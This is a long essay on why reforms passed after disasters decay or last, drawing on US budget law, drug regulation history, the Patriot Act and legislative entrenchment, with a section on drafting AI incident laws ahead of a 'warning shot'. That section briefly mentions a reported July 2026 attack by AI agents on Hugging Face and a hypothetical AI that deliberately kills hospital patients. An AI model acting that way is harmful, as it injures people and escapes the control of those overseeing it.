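# How to make reforms passed after a catastrophe last, from COVID-19 to AI incidents

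## How reforms made after a disaster decay

Governments pass many of their reforms after disasters, when a financial crash or an epidemic has drawn attention to a danger and legislators vote for new powers and money. Attention then moves elsewhere. Some of these reforms last for generations, but others weaken within a few years, often without being repealed, as funding stops, deadlines slip and posts stay empty. Public health specialists have complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect" for decades. Legislators now writing rules on AI incidents face the same problem.

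US funding for Ebola and Zika followed this pattern on a small scale. In December 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa and a few cases in US hospitals, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money. In February 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that causes birth defects and had by then spread through much of the Americas. Congress took until the end of September to provide $1.1 billion. In the meantime, the administration moved about $500 million of the Ebola money to the Zika response, which left less for Ebola.

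Both sums were supplemental appropriations, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as extra funding, typically for urgent and unanticipated needs. Congress provides such money in response to events, but keeping laboratories and stockpiles ready in a quiet year depends on the government's ordinary processes, several of which can fail independently.

### What keeps a reform alive

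A US reform depends on four things, and any one of them can fail while the others remain in place. Congress must pass an authorization, a law that creates a programme or power and may set an end date. It must also pass an appropriation, a law that provides the money, usually for one year. The executive branch must then write detailed rules, sign contracts and spend the money. Finally, the agencies need officials who know how to do the work.

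Congress can authorize a programme without funding it, and it can fund a programme whose authorization expired years ago. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Congress can do the second because the requirement for an authorization comes from House and Senate rules, not from a general statute or the Constitution. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, takes the view that when Congress funds a programme this way, the appropriation in effect carries its own authorization. The practice is common enough that the Congressional Budget Office lists such programmes every year in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*. So an expired authorization need not end a programme. Lapsed legal powers are a harder case, because an appropriation by itself supplies only money.

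Mandatory spending programmes, such as Social Security and Medicare, do not need a yearly vote on their funding. A standing law sets out who qualifies and for how much, and the money goes out even when Congress fails to pass a budget and much of the government shuts down. Stuart Kasdin, who has studied how long federal programmes survive, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that such entitlements made up about 62% of federal spending and yearly appropriations about 30%, half of that for defence. He found that programmes funded by yearly appropriation were the most likely to end in any given year, while programmes with a dedicated source of income tended to last longer. Grants ended sooner than other kinds of spending. Health and science programmes also ended sooner, which surprised him.

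Pandemic preparedness is mostly health and science work, much of it runs on grants, and Congress funds most of it one year at a time. However, Kasdin's results are correlations. Congress may give mandatory funding to programmes that already have powerful supporters, in which case that support explains part of why they last. Moving a programme without such supporters into mandatory spending might help it less than the averages suggest.

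### The routes of decay

The table lists eight decay routes, or ways a reform can lose force. Most of its domestic examples come from *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013), a study of why American reforms often fail to take root. The timing of the Medicare repeal comes from the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*. The example of new financial instruments comes from an essay in *Democracy* by Elaine Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform the federal government.

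| Decay route | What happens | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature abolishes the law | Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which widened health cover for the elderly, 16 months after passing it | A new law |
| Withdrawal | A state leaves an agreement it had joined | President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025 | An executive decision |
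| Postponement | The government moves back the date on which a duty starts | The Obama administration delayed until 2015 the requirement that larger employers provide health insurance | An executive decision or a vote |
| Defunding | The legislature cuts the money or lets it fall behind the task | Republicans in Congress refused to raise financial regulators' budgets significantly after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave them new duties | A vote, or merely a flat budget |
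| Non-execution | The executive does not do what the law requires | By September 2013 regulators had missed 61% of the 280 Dodd-Frank rule deadlines that had passed | Delay or refusal |
| Loss of staff | The people who carry out the law leave | The removal of federal troops from the South helped to end the protection of Black voters after the Civil War | A decision to remove them, or a failure to replace them |
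| Expiry | A law or power reaches its end date | Parts of PAHPA, the main US pandemic preparedness act, lapsed in September 2023 | Nothing |
| Rules left behind by events | The danger changes and the rules do not | Before the 2008 crash, financiers sold new instruments that regulators ignored | Nothing |

Two variants are impoundment and smothering. In impoundment, the executive refuses to spend, or delays spending, money the legislature has provided. The Nixon administration did this to the Clean Water Act of 1972, withholding more than half of the $11 billion that the act provided for sewage works over two years. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration in 1975. Smothering, a term from the political scientist Eric Patashnik, resembles repeal by instalments. As Kelman summarizes the idea in *How to sustain reforms*, the original reform stays on the books while later policies destroy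 its spirit.

The last column of the table matters most for anyone designing a reform. To repeal a federal statute, opponents need majorities in both chambers, usually sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. These hurdles protect whatever happens by default, although Patashnik and Zelizer observe that they made it easy to assume a law was safe once it had cleared them. A law with no end date continues by default, so its opponents must clear the hurdles. If a power has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it, its supporters must clear them instead. A minority far too small to repeal a programme may therefore be large enough to block its renewal.

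Legislators also attract less blame for inaction than for repeal. Opponents can use a repeal vote against them at the next election, but few voters notice when an agency's budget stays flat while its duties double. Patashnik and Zelizer describe the squeeze on the financial regulators' budgets as a strategy largely invisible to the public.

Federal programmes look durable if decay is measured only by outright termination. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that put a programme's chance of termination at 1% a year during its first decade, and its chance of either termination or substantial alteration at 4 to 5% a year. Substantial alteration is therefore three or four times as common as termination. About 15% of programmes are terminated within 20 years, and those that survive the first ten are much less likely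 to be terminated afterwards. These figures probably don't capture missed deadlines or offices without staff, so they are best read as a lower bound on how often programmes decay.

### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) gives the fullest account of why some reforms last and others don't. It follows sweeping changes in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, social welfare and government purchasing through the years after they became law. These reforms served the general public, usually against the wishes of some organized group. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it. Such a reform gives people or firms a stake in its survival, prompts them to make investments that would be costly to reverse, and remakes the surrounding institutions, above all by weakening those its opponents relied on.

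Airline deregulation had all of this. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and it protected established carriers. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year ended the controls and put a sunset clause on the board, which closed at the end of 1984. (A sunset clause can help a reform when it applies to the old system.) Some of the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, as Kelman recounts, while new airlines entered the market and the industry invested in route systems that made sense only without the old controls. Anyone who wanted to restore those controls would have had to build a new agency, against the wishes of companies that existed because the controls had ended.

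The 1978 act deregulating airlines has survived because its supporters no longer have to win the argument every year, and general contentment had little to do with it. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* finds that consumers benefited but calls the transition "long and bumpy", with some groups left worse off. Mystal (2025), in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, was still blaming the act for miserable air travel 47 years later.

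The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was partly undone. A bipartisan bargain, it removed tax breaks that benefited a few taxpayers to pay for lower rates for many. It cut the top rate on individual income from 50% to 28% and the number of tax brackets from fourteen to two (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019, *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*). Within a decade rates had risen and Congress had restored many of the breaks, although the tax code never fully returned to its earlier form. In 2005 a presidential panel counted more than 15,000 changes to the code since the act, according to Kamarck's essay in *Democracy*.

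Congress never repealed the 1986 tax act. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that it eroded because its sponsors left in place the conditions that had produced the tax breaks. Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, lobbyists kept their access, and campaign finance stayed as it was. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Taxpayers at large benefited from the act, but each had too little at stake in any single loophole to organize against it.

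The airline case is only a limited guide for preparedness, because deregulation removed a government activity. Once the board had closed, the reform needed no appropriation or staff of its own, so most of the routes to decay in the table could not affect it. A disease surveillance network or a vaccine stockpile needs money, competent people and a willing executive every year. Patashnik's conditions may still apply, but a preparedness programme has to meet them while facing every kind of decay that deregulation avoided.

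### Why preparedness makes few friends

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a law, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. In the standard example, Social Security gave retired people an income to defend, and over time they became the most politically active age group in the United States. Cases like this don't show that every useful programme will build its own constituency if it survives for a few years.

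Patashnik and Zelizer think that this conclusion rests on a skewed sample. Drawing on a review by the political scientist Andrea Campbell, they point out that researchers mostly studied programmes where feedback had appeared. One programme where it did not was Model Cities, which was meant in the 1960s to concentrate urban aid on about a dozen distressed cities. To win enough votes, its sponsors widened eligibility to 227 congressional districts without adding money. Each place received too little to care about, and within a few years the government had folded the programme into another funding stream. Delaying benefits does similar harm. Even Social Security was in trouble early on, because workers began paying the tax in 1937 but retirement benefits were not due until 1942. Congress rescued it in 1939 by bringing the first payments forward to 1940 and making them more generous.

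A reform's origin in a crisis can also count against it. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young people in the Depression, never gained a permanent place in government because politicians saw it as a response to temporary conditions, and it ended when the war created other demand for labour. Patashnik and Zelizer expected that once markets had recovered, opponents of Dodd-Frank would likewise dismiss the law as a response to a crash long past. Opponents can make this argument against any reform passed after a disaster, and it becomes more persuasive each year the disaster does not recur, even when the reform is what prevents it.

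Preparedness has most of these weaknesses. Pensioners know who sends their cheques, but people whom a surveillance team saves by stopping an outbreak early never find out, and neither do the relatives who might otherwise have written to Congress. The costs are immediate and appear in a budget. Patashnik said in the Niskanen Center interview that rules that reduce the spread of infection at the margin may do great good, but that it is much harder to build a broad coalition around them than around a benefit people can see.

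Reforms with diffuse benefits can last, as the Clean Air Act has. The aviation safety reforms that followed the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island are another example. Kamarck organized the commission that President Clinton set up after the crash, and by her account the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration both resisted its recommendations. A decade later, the *New York Times* reported a significant improvement in airline safety and gave the reforms part of the credit. Kamarck is not a neutral witness, and air travel has an advantage over epidemic control because millions of people board aircraft every week and think about crashes when they do.

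Patashnik and Zelizer argue that when reforms with scattered beneficiaries have generated support, it is usually because they shifted institutions in favour of common interests or gave the organizations that deliver the service something to protect. For preparedness, that means seeking support beyond the public, from state health departments, hospitals, laboratories and vaccine manufacturers, which know exactly what they would lose if the money stopped. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to ask before enactment whether a policy is likely to build such a constituency, alongside the usual questions about cost and fairness. One risk is that a manufacturer with a stockpile contract will lobby to keep it, even though the next outbreak may require a different product.

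## Bills drafted before the disaster

Writing a law takes months or years, and a disaster may hold the public's attention for only a few weeks. Advocates of a reform can draft the bill in advance, so that Congress has a finished text while legislators still want to act. Some AI policy groups are now drafting bills for incidents that have not happened yet. The case for drafting early rests mostly on a few well-known US laws, and it is stronger for getting a law passed than for making it last.

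### How a bill gets through a policy window

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, looking for a solution and adopting one were mostly separate processes in government rather than steps in a sequence. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his model to the "garbage can" theory of organizations from 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

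In Kingdon's model, worsening statistics, complaints about existing programmes or a disaster draw officials' attention to one problem over others. Specialists meanwhile work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Separately, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what legislators think they can support. A policy window opens when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favourable. Someone then has to connect the three, usually a "policy entrepreneur", Kingdon's term for a person who spends time and money promoting a favoured idea. If nobody does so before officials turn to other problems, no law passes.

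The political scientist Thomas Birkland points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that supporters and opponents of change both know how short the window is. Supporters hurry to attach their proposal to the event, while opponents try to delay action until people start thinking about the cost. Time spent on drafting therefore helps the opponents. But a finished draft supplies only one of the three things a window requires, and its drafters have little control over the other two.

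### Which disasters change policy

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland narrowed the term, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls his version the gold standard in disaster research. For Birkland, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms an identifiable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

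Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) argues that most such events change what a policy field discusses, but that what happens next depends partly on who works in that field. A community of seismologists and engineers had proposals to offer after earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. Visible damage matters too. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 coated Alaskan wildlife in oil and broke a long deadlock in Congress. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage, and the industry could present it as proof that its safety systems worked.

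School shootings seldom change policy much, even though they are sudden, horrifying and immediately known to everyone. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to deep conflict, with each side repeatedly promoting its own explanation. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, these explanations included guns, video games and lax parenting. Birkland found that Congress acted mainly on harsher penalties and money for school security, which raised few constitutional difficulties.

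Epidemics fit Birkland's definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of COVID-19, Ebola and three other diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* between 1995 and 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, but it developed over months, struck everywhere, and did not surprise the experts. Writing in the pandemic's second year, they concluded that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense and had not yet taught governments much that they could apply to similar hazards. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead treats COVID-19 as a prime example of a focusing event, though one full of misinformation and political polarization. Either way, the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the law that follows. DeLeo and colleagues add that many post-disaster laws just put more money into existing programmes, with no check on whether those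 programmes work.

### Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the US government to act against adulterated or falsely labelled medicines, but it did not require companies to test a new drug before selling it. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement, soon nicknamed the Tugwell Bill after Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture. It would have extended federal control to cosmetics and medical devices, made it easier to prosecute false claims of a cure, and given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over advertising. Drug makers and advertisers fought the bill.

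The bill's supporters spent the next few years working on its text and building public support. The FDA assembled an exhibit of harmful products that were legal under the 1906 act, and a reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb, an FDA official, wrote a book with the same title. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) credits the book with helping to win over the women's groups that became the bill's most important allies. By 1937, the two sides had resolved most of their disagreements, but the bill was stuck in Congress, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

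That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died, while FDA's *Milestones in US Food and Drug Law History* gives a total of 107. The FDA could seize the product largely because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

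President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. The poisonings had led Congress to add the law's most famous provision, which the Tugwell Bill had lacked. Manufacturers now had to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. The bill's advertising provisions were the main part left out of the law, because Congress had given most of the power to regulate advertising to the Federal Trade Commission three months earlier.

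Historians disagree about how much the disaster contributed. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* says public outcry propelled the bill through Congress. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. In his account, supporters spent the five years trying to stop Congress from passing a law without the provisions they considered essential. If Cavers is right, the poisonings mainly affected the law's timing and its provisions on new drugs.

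### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The next major drug law began as an attempt to lower prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. It would have required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. To bring prices down, it would also have made companies license their drug patents to competitors after three years. By early summer 1962, Kefauver's opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the licensing rule and weakened much of the rest, with help from Kennedy administration officials.

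In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The company that hoped to sell it in America had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, with little supervision. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October. The scandal had saved the requirement to prove that drugs worked, though not the licensing rule, and had led Congress to add new rules on human trials, including patients' consent. The amendments also ended a provision of the 1938 act that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within a set time.

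The law did not closely match the disaster. Thalidomide was dangerous but worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had used powers from the 1938 act to keep it off the American market. Requiring proof that drugs work was an existing proposal that thalidomide made politically possible. Kefauver got a landmark law, but without the provision that would have done most for his original purpose.

### The Patriot Act

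Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act widened the government's powers to search, wiretap and collect records. Birkland writes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The Clinton administration had also sought broader wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but Congress turned it down. When the Act passed, no inquiry had yet established what went wrong. The 9/11 Commission began work more than a year after the attacks and published its report in 2004.

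Congress had put an end date on several of these powers, and the dispute over them returned at each renewal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one provision of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress banned that practice in 2015 and let the provision lapse in 2020. Having the text ready let Congress act quickly, but it did not persuade the people who had objected to the same ideas in the 1990s.

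### Ready bills that failed

People picked out all three laws as successes afterwards. The same is true of the examples in gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay for AI safety advocates. It argues that existing proposals determine almost all the content of crisis legislation, and cites the Patriot Act, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and the 2008 bank rescue, which it traces to a three-page Treasury proposal. The essay presents its main claim as a hypothesis to test, and the bank rescue shows why it needs testing. The House voted down the first version of the bill, Congress added hundreds of pages, and the Treasury then spent much of the money on bank shares instead of the troubled mortgage assets it had said it would buy.

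A fair test would also count the prepared bills that never became law. Specialists in most fields have drafts on hand at any time, so almost any law passed after a disaster will have an earlier draft, whether or not that draft led to the law.

The federal ban on assault weapons is a clear case of a prepared bill failing after a disaster. Congress enacted a ten-year ban in 1994, and Senator Dianne Feinstein failed to get it renewed before it expired in 2004. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and Feinstein introduced an updated ban the next month. The proposal was unusually well prepared, since an earlier version had been law for a decade, and the shooting met every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The whole country was paying attention, but the Senate rejected the ban by 60 votes to 40 in April 2013.

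Sandy Hook suggests that a bill drafted in advance helps most when legislators already want to act but lack time or details, as they did with the drug bill of 1937.

### Waiting for an AI warning shot

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a warning shot to change the politics. By this they mean a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to act. Writers on AI safety forums have proposed criteria that such an event would have to meet:

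- It happens, and early enough for governments to respond.
- It is vivid and sudden, and it surprises people who were not already worried.
- People blame AI for it, and want limits on AI development as a result.
- A credible response is ready, with well-placed advocates.

The second of these resembles Birkland's definition. Most candidates seem to fail the third. If someone used AI to make a pandemic virus, investigators might never prove it, given that the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. AI's part in an attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but companies could reply that defenders now need better AI. The same writers think it quite plausible that no event will meet all the criteria. But they set a high bar because they want a halt to the most advanced AI development. A law requiring companies to report incidents would not need a public backlash against the technology, since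 air travel has had compulsory accident investigation for decades without one.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the idea is circular, because people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. A near miss does no great harm by definition, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a warning shot would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than the ones its authors fear, and that AI companies could use it as a reason to speed up.

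Others doubt that the public would understand what had happened. One campaigner imagines an AI system that deliberately kills several thousand intensive care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time, some hospitals blame a power cut and others faulty software, and most people settle on an explanation before investigators find the true one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get such different news that they may not hear the same warning. The campaigner proposes explaining the danger to people beforehand, much as the FDA's exhibit and Lamb's book did before the sulfanilamide deaths.

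*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that preparation is needed because a good response is far from guaranteed. It also argues that partial failures have become more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed, because companies replace their models often and the models are very capable at some tasks and poor at others. Readers later commented that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looked like the kind of event it had described. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree in advance which events would require action, so that an incident would be harder to explain away afterwards.

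David Scott Krueger doubts that reform requires a disaster. In "Warning Shots: A Theory" he argues that politicians could wait for other disasters to strike before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas AI threatens them too. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The comparison partly undercuts his argument, because governments that understood the danger built the bombs anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament after 1945 but never agreed on terms.

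### Does early drafting make a law last?

Kingdon built his model to explain how issues and proposals reach the point of decision. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes later work that applies it to the stages after that, but nothing in the basic model implies that an older text will outlast a newer one. The three laws don't support that idea either. The 1938 act is still the basis of American drug regulation, and the safety review that Congress added after the poisonings has lasted as well as any provision drafted in 1933. The Patriot Act drew on proposals that were years old, but some of its main surveillance powers have lapsed.

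The bargaining that took place while a bill waited may matter more than when it was drafted. The drug industry spent five years bargaining over the 1938 law and won real concessions, so it had less reason to challenge the law after it passed. The Patriot Act also drew on old proposals, but its drafters had reached no such settlement with their critics. The drug laws also had no end date, and established manufacturers, having paid for the required tests, had a reason to want new rivals to pay for them too. This is close to Patashnik's explanation of why reforms survive. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but none of the causes depends on when a bill was drafted.

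Drafting a bill early leaves time to deal with the ways reforms decay. Its drafters can decide whether a power needs an end date, where the money will come from in years without a disaster, and which organizations would defend the programme. People drafting in the weeks after a disaster are likely to leave such questions for later. Provisions drafted early may still be bargained away, as Kefauver's licensing rule was, and a draft on AI can go out of date before there is a chance to pass it. Even if every clause passes, a later Congress can amend or repeal it.

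## Why one legislature cannot bind the next

A legislature that passes a reform after a disaster cannot require its successors to keep it. Congress can repeal any ordinary statute by passing another, even one written to be permanent. Lawyers use "entrenchment" to mean making a rule harder to repeal than it was to enact, and in the United States the only fully reliable way to do that is to amend the Constitution. Scholars disagree about whether the ban on entrenching ordinary laws is well founded, but courts apply it. Congress tried to protect part of the 2010 health law from repeal, but the protection failed within eight years.

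### Sources of the rule

The English jurist William Blackstone argued in the 1760s that Parliament is always sovereign, so no earlier Parliament can be superior to the present one. A. V. Dicey, the leading constitutional lawyer of Victorian Britain, wrote in 1885 that Parliament could change any law. The hardest cases for his view were the acts of union with Scotland and Ireland, which Parliament had entrenched. Dicey replied that later Parliaments had disregarded parts of both. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, think these cases count against him, since the acts had by then lasted longer than many constitutions.

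A recent British case supports Dicey. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to reach that number, so it introduced a bill to set an election date. The bill needed only a simple majority, and Parliament passed it within days.

The US Supreme Court took the same view in Newton v. Commissioners (1879). An Ohio law had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. The Court sided with the later legislature, reasoning that each legislature has the same power over public matters as those before it. In Dorsey v. United States (2012), the Court repeated that one Congress cannot bind a later one.

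Congress can override an old law without expressly repealing it. If two statutes conflict and cannot be reconciled, courts follow the later one.

### The challenge to the rule

Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers to repeal the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by applying the requirement to its own repeal as well. Opponents could still evade the law, for example by ordering the police to ignore cyclists, but people try to evade every kind of law, and courts deal with such attempts.

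Blackstone argued that one legislature cannot bind the next because successive legislatures must have equal authority. Posner and Vermeule answer that if each may bind those that follow, they all have the same power, so equal authority does not rule out binding. They also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which are widely accepted. Entrenchment stops a later legislature from ending a law by voting to repeal it, and a sunset clause stops it from keeping a law by doing nothing. They call the two mirror images and see no good reason to allow only one.

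Posner and Vermeule also find nothing in the Constitution that bars one Congress from binding a later one. Article I lists Congress's powers without dividing them between one Congress and the next. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport had based the rule against binding later legislatures on history and the traditional understanding of legislative power. Posner and Vermeule consider this argument self-defeating, because it would bind present legislatures to the practice of past ones.

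The democratic objection to entrenchment is that it lets an old majority defeat a new one. Posner and Vermeule reply that ordinary decisions do this too. To keep bicycles out of a park, a legislature could ban them and require a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel, which a later majority might not want to pay to pave. Posner and Vermeule see no difference in principle between the two. But a later majority can pave the paths if it finds the money, whereas to repeal the ban it must win over part of the minority, however much it is willing to spend.

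Posner and Vermeule also see practical uses for entrenchment. A government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that only a supermajority could repudiate the debt. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law.

Defenders of the rule soon replied that text, history and structure together show that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenchment, and that entrenchment would be bad policy in any case. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) also replied directly in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) judged that scholars had made little progress in resolving the tension between stable law and majority rule.

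Procedural hurdles are harder to classify. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) gives the example of Congress protecting the location of the national capital by requiring hearings or supermajorities before either chamber could vote to move it. Some opponents of entrenchment would object to some of these rules, but nobody objects to all of them, because the Senate already requires a supermajority to end debate on most bills. Congress used hurdles like these in 2010.

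### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a 15-member board to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly. If projected spending per patient grew faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a law blocking them. The idea was to let experts make unpopular cuts that elected politicians would avoid.

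The act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2011), protected this arrangement by barring both chambers from considering any bill that weakened the board's proposals without saving as much money, or any bill that changed the subsection containing these limits. The Senate could waive the bar by a vote of three-fifths of its members, normally 60.

The act also let Congress end the automatic cuts through a special joint resolution, whose title and wording the act fixed in advance. A member had to introduce it between 1 January and 1 February 2017, three-fifths of all members had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017. In return, supporters would get a quick Senate vote with no amendments. If the resolution became law in time, the board would close on 16 August 2018.

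One clause could have made the board even harder for Congress to control. Read literally, the clause let Congress block proposals for 2020 and later years only if Congress had also passed the 2017 resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) treats passing the resolution and blocking proposals as alternatives, and no court had to decide which reading was right.

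The limits were weak because they were rules of procedure, which the Constitution lets each chamber set for itself. Congress acknowledged in the act that either chamber could change them at any time. On the opening day of Congress in 2013, 2015 and 2017, the House voted that the protected subsection would not apply to it. The limits stayed in force in the Senate, but most bills already needed 60 votes there.

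According to *House Report 112-412*, a House committee's version of a 2011 repeal bill would have abolished the board but left the protected subsection in place. At least some drafters therefore seem to have taken the bar seriously. In January 2017 a member introduced the special resolution, one day before the deadline for introducing it. It had 207 cosponsors, 25 of them Democrats, but ProPublica's *H.J.RES.51* (2017) shows no major action after 3 February, and the August deadline for enacting it passed.

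Congress then repealed the board by ordinary means. The House waived all points of order, which are formal objections that a bill breaks the rules, and passed a separate repeal bill by 307 votes to 111 on 2 November 2017. That was more than the 261 votes, three-fifths of the full House, that the special resolution would have required. In February 2018, congressional leaders put the repeal in a large budget bill. *H. Res. 734* (2018), which the House passed by 224 votes to 193, let it take up that bill "without intervention of any point of order".

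The Senate passed the budget bill by 71 to 28 and the House by 240 to 186, as Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 (P.L. 115-123)* (2018) records. President Trump signed it on 9 February, and the repeal took effect that day. ProPublica's *House Vote 68* lists 431 members at the time, so three-fifths would have been 259. The House therefore abolished the board with 19 fewer votes than the special procedure demanded. (Members were voting on the whole budget bill, so these totals do not measure support for the repeal itself.)

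Congress could abolish the board because its legal protections were weak, but many members also had political reasons to want it gone. By 2017 the trigger for cuts had never been met and no president had nominated anyone to the board, so it had no staff or record to defend. Mary Grealy, a health industry representative, told a House committee in July 2017 that nearly 800 organizations wanted it abolished (Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*). The Congressional Budget Office expected repeal to add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending between 2022 and 2027, a cost spread across all taxpayers. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) describes the repeal as the latest of several bipartisan votes against measures to control health spending.

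### Defaults and veto points

Ordinary statutes still have protection, because a repeal has to clear the same hurdles as any other federal law. Opponents can usually block it with 41 votes in the Senate. If it passes both chambers, the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto.

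The rest of the Affordable Care Act survived this way. President Obama vetoed a bill repealing much of it in January 2016. In July 2017, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, the Senate rejected a narrower repeal by 51 votes to 49. The Republicans were using a special budget procedure that needed only a simple majority instead of 60 votes, and they fell one vote short.

These hurdles make the default hard to change, so an end date raises the support a programme needs to survive. If Congress creates a disease surveillance programme with no end date, its supporters can prevent repeal if they control the House, or 41 Senate seats, or the White House and enough votes in one chamber to sustain a veto. If the programme's legal authority expires after five years, its supporters normally need the House, 60 senators and the president's signature to renew it before the deadline.

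Renewal can fail even when large majorities in both chambers support it. In 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to extend Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire that March. The Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16 in May. President Trump then threatened a veto, the chambers never agreed on a final text, and the provisions were never renewed.

In 1790, James Madison answered Thomas Jefferson's proposal that laws should expire after each generation. He warned that as each deadline approached, there would be violent struggles between people who wanted to revive the old laws and people who wanted to change them. The simplest way to protect a reform is to leave out an end date, although this does not secure yearly funding. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, which is the main democratic argument for easy repeal.

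### Substitutes for entrenchment

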